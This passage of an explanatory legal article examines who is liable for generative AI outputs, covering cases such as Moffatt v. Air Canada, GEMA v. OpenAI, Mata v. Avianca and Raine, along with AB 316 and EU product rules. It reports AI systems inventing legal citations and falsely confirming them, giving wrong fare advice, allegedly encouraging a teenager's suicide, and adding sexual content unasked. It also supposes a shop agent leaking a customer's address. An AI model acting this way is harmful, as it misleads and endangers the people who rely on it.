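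American defendants may also try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for content that others provide. The protection doesn't cover content that the website is even partly responsible for creating or developing, and Grok's images have at least two contributors. Salvaggio notes that it is unsettled whether the protection extends to generative AI at all.

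By early December 2026, the main disputes had reached these stages:

| Dispute | Whom the claim or law targets | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Offlimits' case in Amsterdam | Developer and platform | Interim order against the companies, March 2026 |
| xAI's suit against Harwood | User | Complaint, July 2026 |
| Minnesota's law | Developer | Provisional suspension, by early October 2026 |
| Asato's claim in London | Developer | Company's defence, October 2026 |
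| Virginia's and Oregon's suits | Developer and platform | Complaints, November 2026 |

Of these, only the Amsterdam case has produced a ruling that a company must answer for outputs that its users request.

### A deployer, a developer and some lawyers

In some other cases, the parties disagree less about what the user asked for, so it is easier to see why a court held one defendant responsible rather than another.

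In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the deployer, Air Canada, liable. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, as Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) explains.

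The airline also pointed out that another page of its site gave the correct rule. The tribunal replied that Moffatt couldn't reasonably be expected to check one part of the site against another, because he had no reason to know that one was more accurate. The ruling doesn't depend on whether the chatbot was an agent or on how it worked, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The airline would probably still have had to pay if a human employee, who would certainly have been an agent, had given the same wrong answer.

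In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known songs when asked for them. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for these outputs because their prompts produced them. The court held OpenAI responsible both for storing the lyrics in its models and for reproducing them, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had selected the training data, built the models and run them. The judgment was not final when the court gave it.

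The simplicity of the prompts mattered because someone who asks for a song's lyrics supplies none of them. If a user had pasted in the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to repeat them, the copying would have come from the user. An intermediate case is a user who works hard to extract a text that the model rarely reproduces. OpenAI accused The New York Times of this in 2024, alleging that the newspaper needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the outputs in its copyright complaint.

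Courts have usually held lawyers responsible for invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got a false confirmation. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted them for standing by the cases after others could not find them.

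In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. He said that he had written the brief himself and asked ChatGPT only to improve the writing, not realising that it would add false quotations. The fine was still fair, because he had signed and filed the brief without reading the final version. The court did not decide what OpenAI might owe to a client whose lawyer relied on its product, since OpenAI was not a party.

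A developer can also win, as OpenAI did in a Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the claim was false, and never published it. The result might have been different if a reader who couldn't check the claim had believed it.

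The lawyers and Moffatt all relied on false information, but only the lawyers had a legal duty to verify it. This suggests that courts weigh who could reasonably check an output much more heavily than how well someone phrased a question.

### The misuse defence in Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT. It cited terms that forbid minors from using the service without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

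The two sides' pleadings don't establish what happened. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that forbids a particular use in its terms has evidently foreseen it, so the defence is difficult to make in principle. This also applies to xAI, whose terms forbid users from undressing people in images.

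Foreseeing a danger doesn't make a company liable for every harm that follows. OpenAI can still argue that its warnings and safeguards were reasonable, or that something else caused the death. If a jury thought the user was partly at fault, it could reduce the damages without rejecting the claim. But vulnerable people will predictably bring their distress to a product that answers personal questions at any hour, so it is hard to argue that only the user could have anticipated this.

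### What the terms of use say

Most companies put responsibility for prompts and outputs on the user. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 make the user responsible for all "Content", which includes both the user's input and the model's output, and for ensuring that it breaks no law. Users must also check that output is accurate and suitable before relying on it. In return, OpenAI gives them any rights it has in the output.

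Under these terms, a user who types a four-word prompt is responsible for both the prompt and the thousand words the model returns. Agreeing to the terms shows that the user accepted this responsibility, not that the user controlled the output. The terms also bind only the people who agreed to them, so a woman whose photograph a stranger altered with Grok isn't bound by the stranger's agreement with xAI.

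Even users may not have agreed to a company's terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that in August 2026, a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't make xAI's terms conspicuous enough. The company therefore couldn't use a clause in those terms to move a user's privacy suit to Texas. In another dispute, covered by KQED, xAI argued that three users of X had accepted new terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The users' lawyers replied that xAI hadn't shown that their clients agreed.

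xAI has also used its terms against someone who says she was a victim. It sued the commentator Ashley St. Clair for breaking them by bringing her case over sexualised images in New York. In October, a Texas judge refused to dismiss the company's suit, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. That ruling concerned where she could sue, not who was responsible for the images.

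Business customers often get better terms. OpenAI has promised to defend companies that build on its models if somebody sues them for copyright infringement over an output. The promise doesn't apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing, ignored the safety features, or had no right to use the input. This division is more sensible than the one in the consumer terms because it makes customers responsible for what they knew and controlled, and OpenAI responsible for faults in its model. Consumers don't get this protection, though they are less able to find such faults.

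### "The AI did it" in California

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and it bars these defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a shop's AI agent sends a customer's private address to another customer, though nobody told it to. The shop can't escape liability by saying that the agent decided to do it. AB 316 still lets the shop argue that the disclosure didn't cause the customer's loss, that the shop couldn't have foreseen it, or that another company was partly at fault. The misuse defence in *Raine* is also the kind AB 316 allows, because it blames a person.

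AB 316 doesn't settle whether a model is an agent. A judge must apply the law in the same way whether they think the shop's system acted for goals of its own or was only a tool. But AB 316 doesn't make the shop automatically liable. If the shop took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the error, a claim that requires negligence would fail, and the customer might have no one to recover damages from, a kind of responsibility gap that AB 316 can't close.

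### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm, because it doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

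Several of its rules bear on arguments about prompts:

- A court has to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.
- A company can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party also contributed to the damage. It may owe less if the victim was at fault.
- A company can't use a contract to exclude this liability.
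- If a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The first rule makes it harder to blame clumsy prompts, since people predictably write them. The last rule could help when the user no longer has the prompt but the company does.

Most of the cases above would still fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for things used only for work. Invasion of privacy or purely financial loss isn't enough on its own. Moffatt's lost discount would therefore not qualify, and Asato's claim would not qualify without a recognised injury.

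It is also unclear how far the directive covers bad advice. Its preamble distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which isn't. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the printed newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's dangerous answer resembles that column in some ways, but it also resembles a faulty medical device, since the fault may lie in software that gives the same sort of answer to thousands of people. Courts will have to decide which comparison is better.

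### Too little control to be an author

Companies that face lawsuits tend to stress how much the user controls. The US Copyright Office reached nearly the opposite conclusion about authorship. In a January 2025 report on copyright and AI, it said that with the systems generally available at the time, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output.

The Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives an artist. The client supplies an idea, but the artist decides how to express it, and copyright protects only the expression. Its example was a prompt for a picture of a cat in spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt left open many details of the resulting picture, such as the cat's breed and expression. The picture also included an out-of-place human hand holding the newspaper.

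The Office also relied on the fact that the same prompt can produce different outputs. Some people had argued that Jackson Pollock is the author of his paintings even though he could not predict where every drop of paint would land. The Office replied that authorship depends on control rather than predictability, and that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and where to add paint. It was also not persuaded by users who try hundreds of prompts and keep the best result, which it likened to rolling dice again.

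Users can still own their edits to an output or the way they arrange several outputs. If they upload their own drawing, they keep their rights in whatever part of it remains visible in the output. Countries disagree about whether prompting can make someone an author. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of an AI-generated portrait because he had chosen the prompts, adjusted the settings and refined the picture through several attempts.

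Even if the Copyright Office is right that users control outputs too little to own them, users could still be liable for those outputs. An author has to control the expression, but controlling whatever makes the output harmful can be enough for liability. Someone who asks for a nude picture of a colleague could be liable because they choose the colleague and the nudity, which are what make the picture wrong, even though they don't choose the lighting or the angle.

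Sometimes a person is responsible for content they didn't control because they decided what to do with it. The lawyer in *Noland* didn't write the false quotations, but he decided to file them. Copyright law can be stricter. Suppose a café owner asks for a picture of a wolf in the snow, gets a close copy of a photograph she has never seen, and prints it on her menus. She isn't the author of the picture, but in the United States she could be liable because infringement doesn't have to be intentional. The damages might be lower if she didn't know she was infringing. Most people would still not blame her, and she might reasonably feel that the developer should pay.

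The Copyright Office's view therefore doesn't refute xAI's claim that Harwood is liable for his images, but it does count against the idea that typing a prompt gives someone control over everything in the output. If a user asks Grok for an ordinary portrait and the company's software adds sexual content, the user has too little control to be the author of that content or, before seeing it, to be liable for it. Sharing the picture afterwards is a new decision, and the user can be liable for it.
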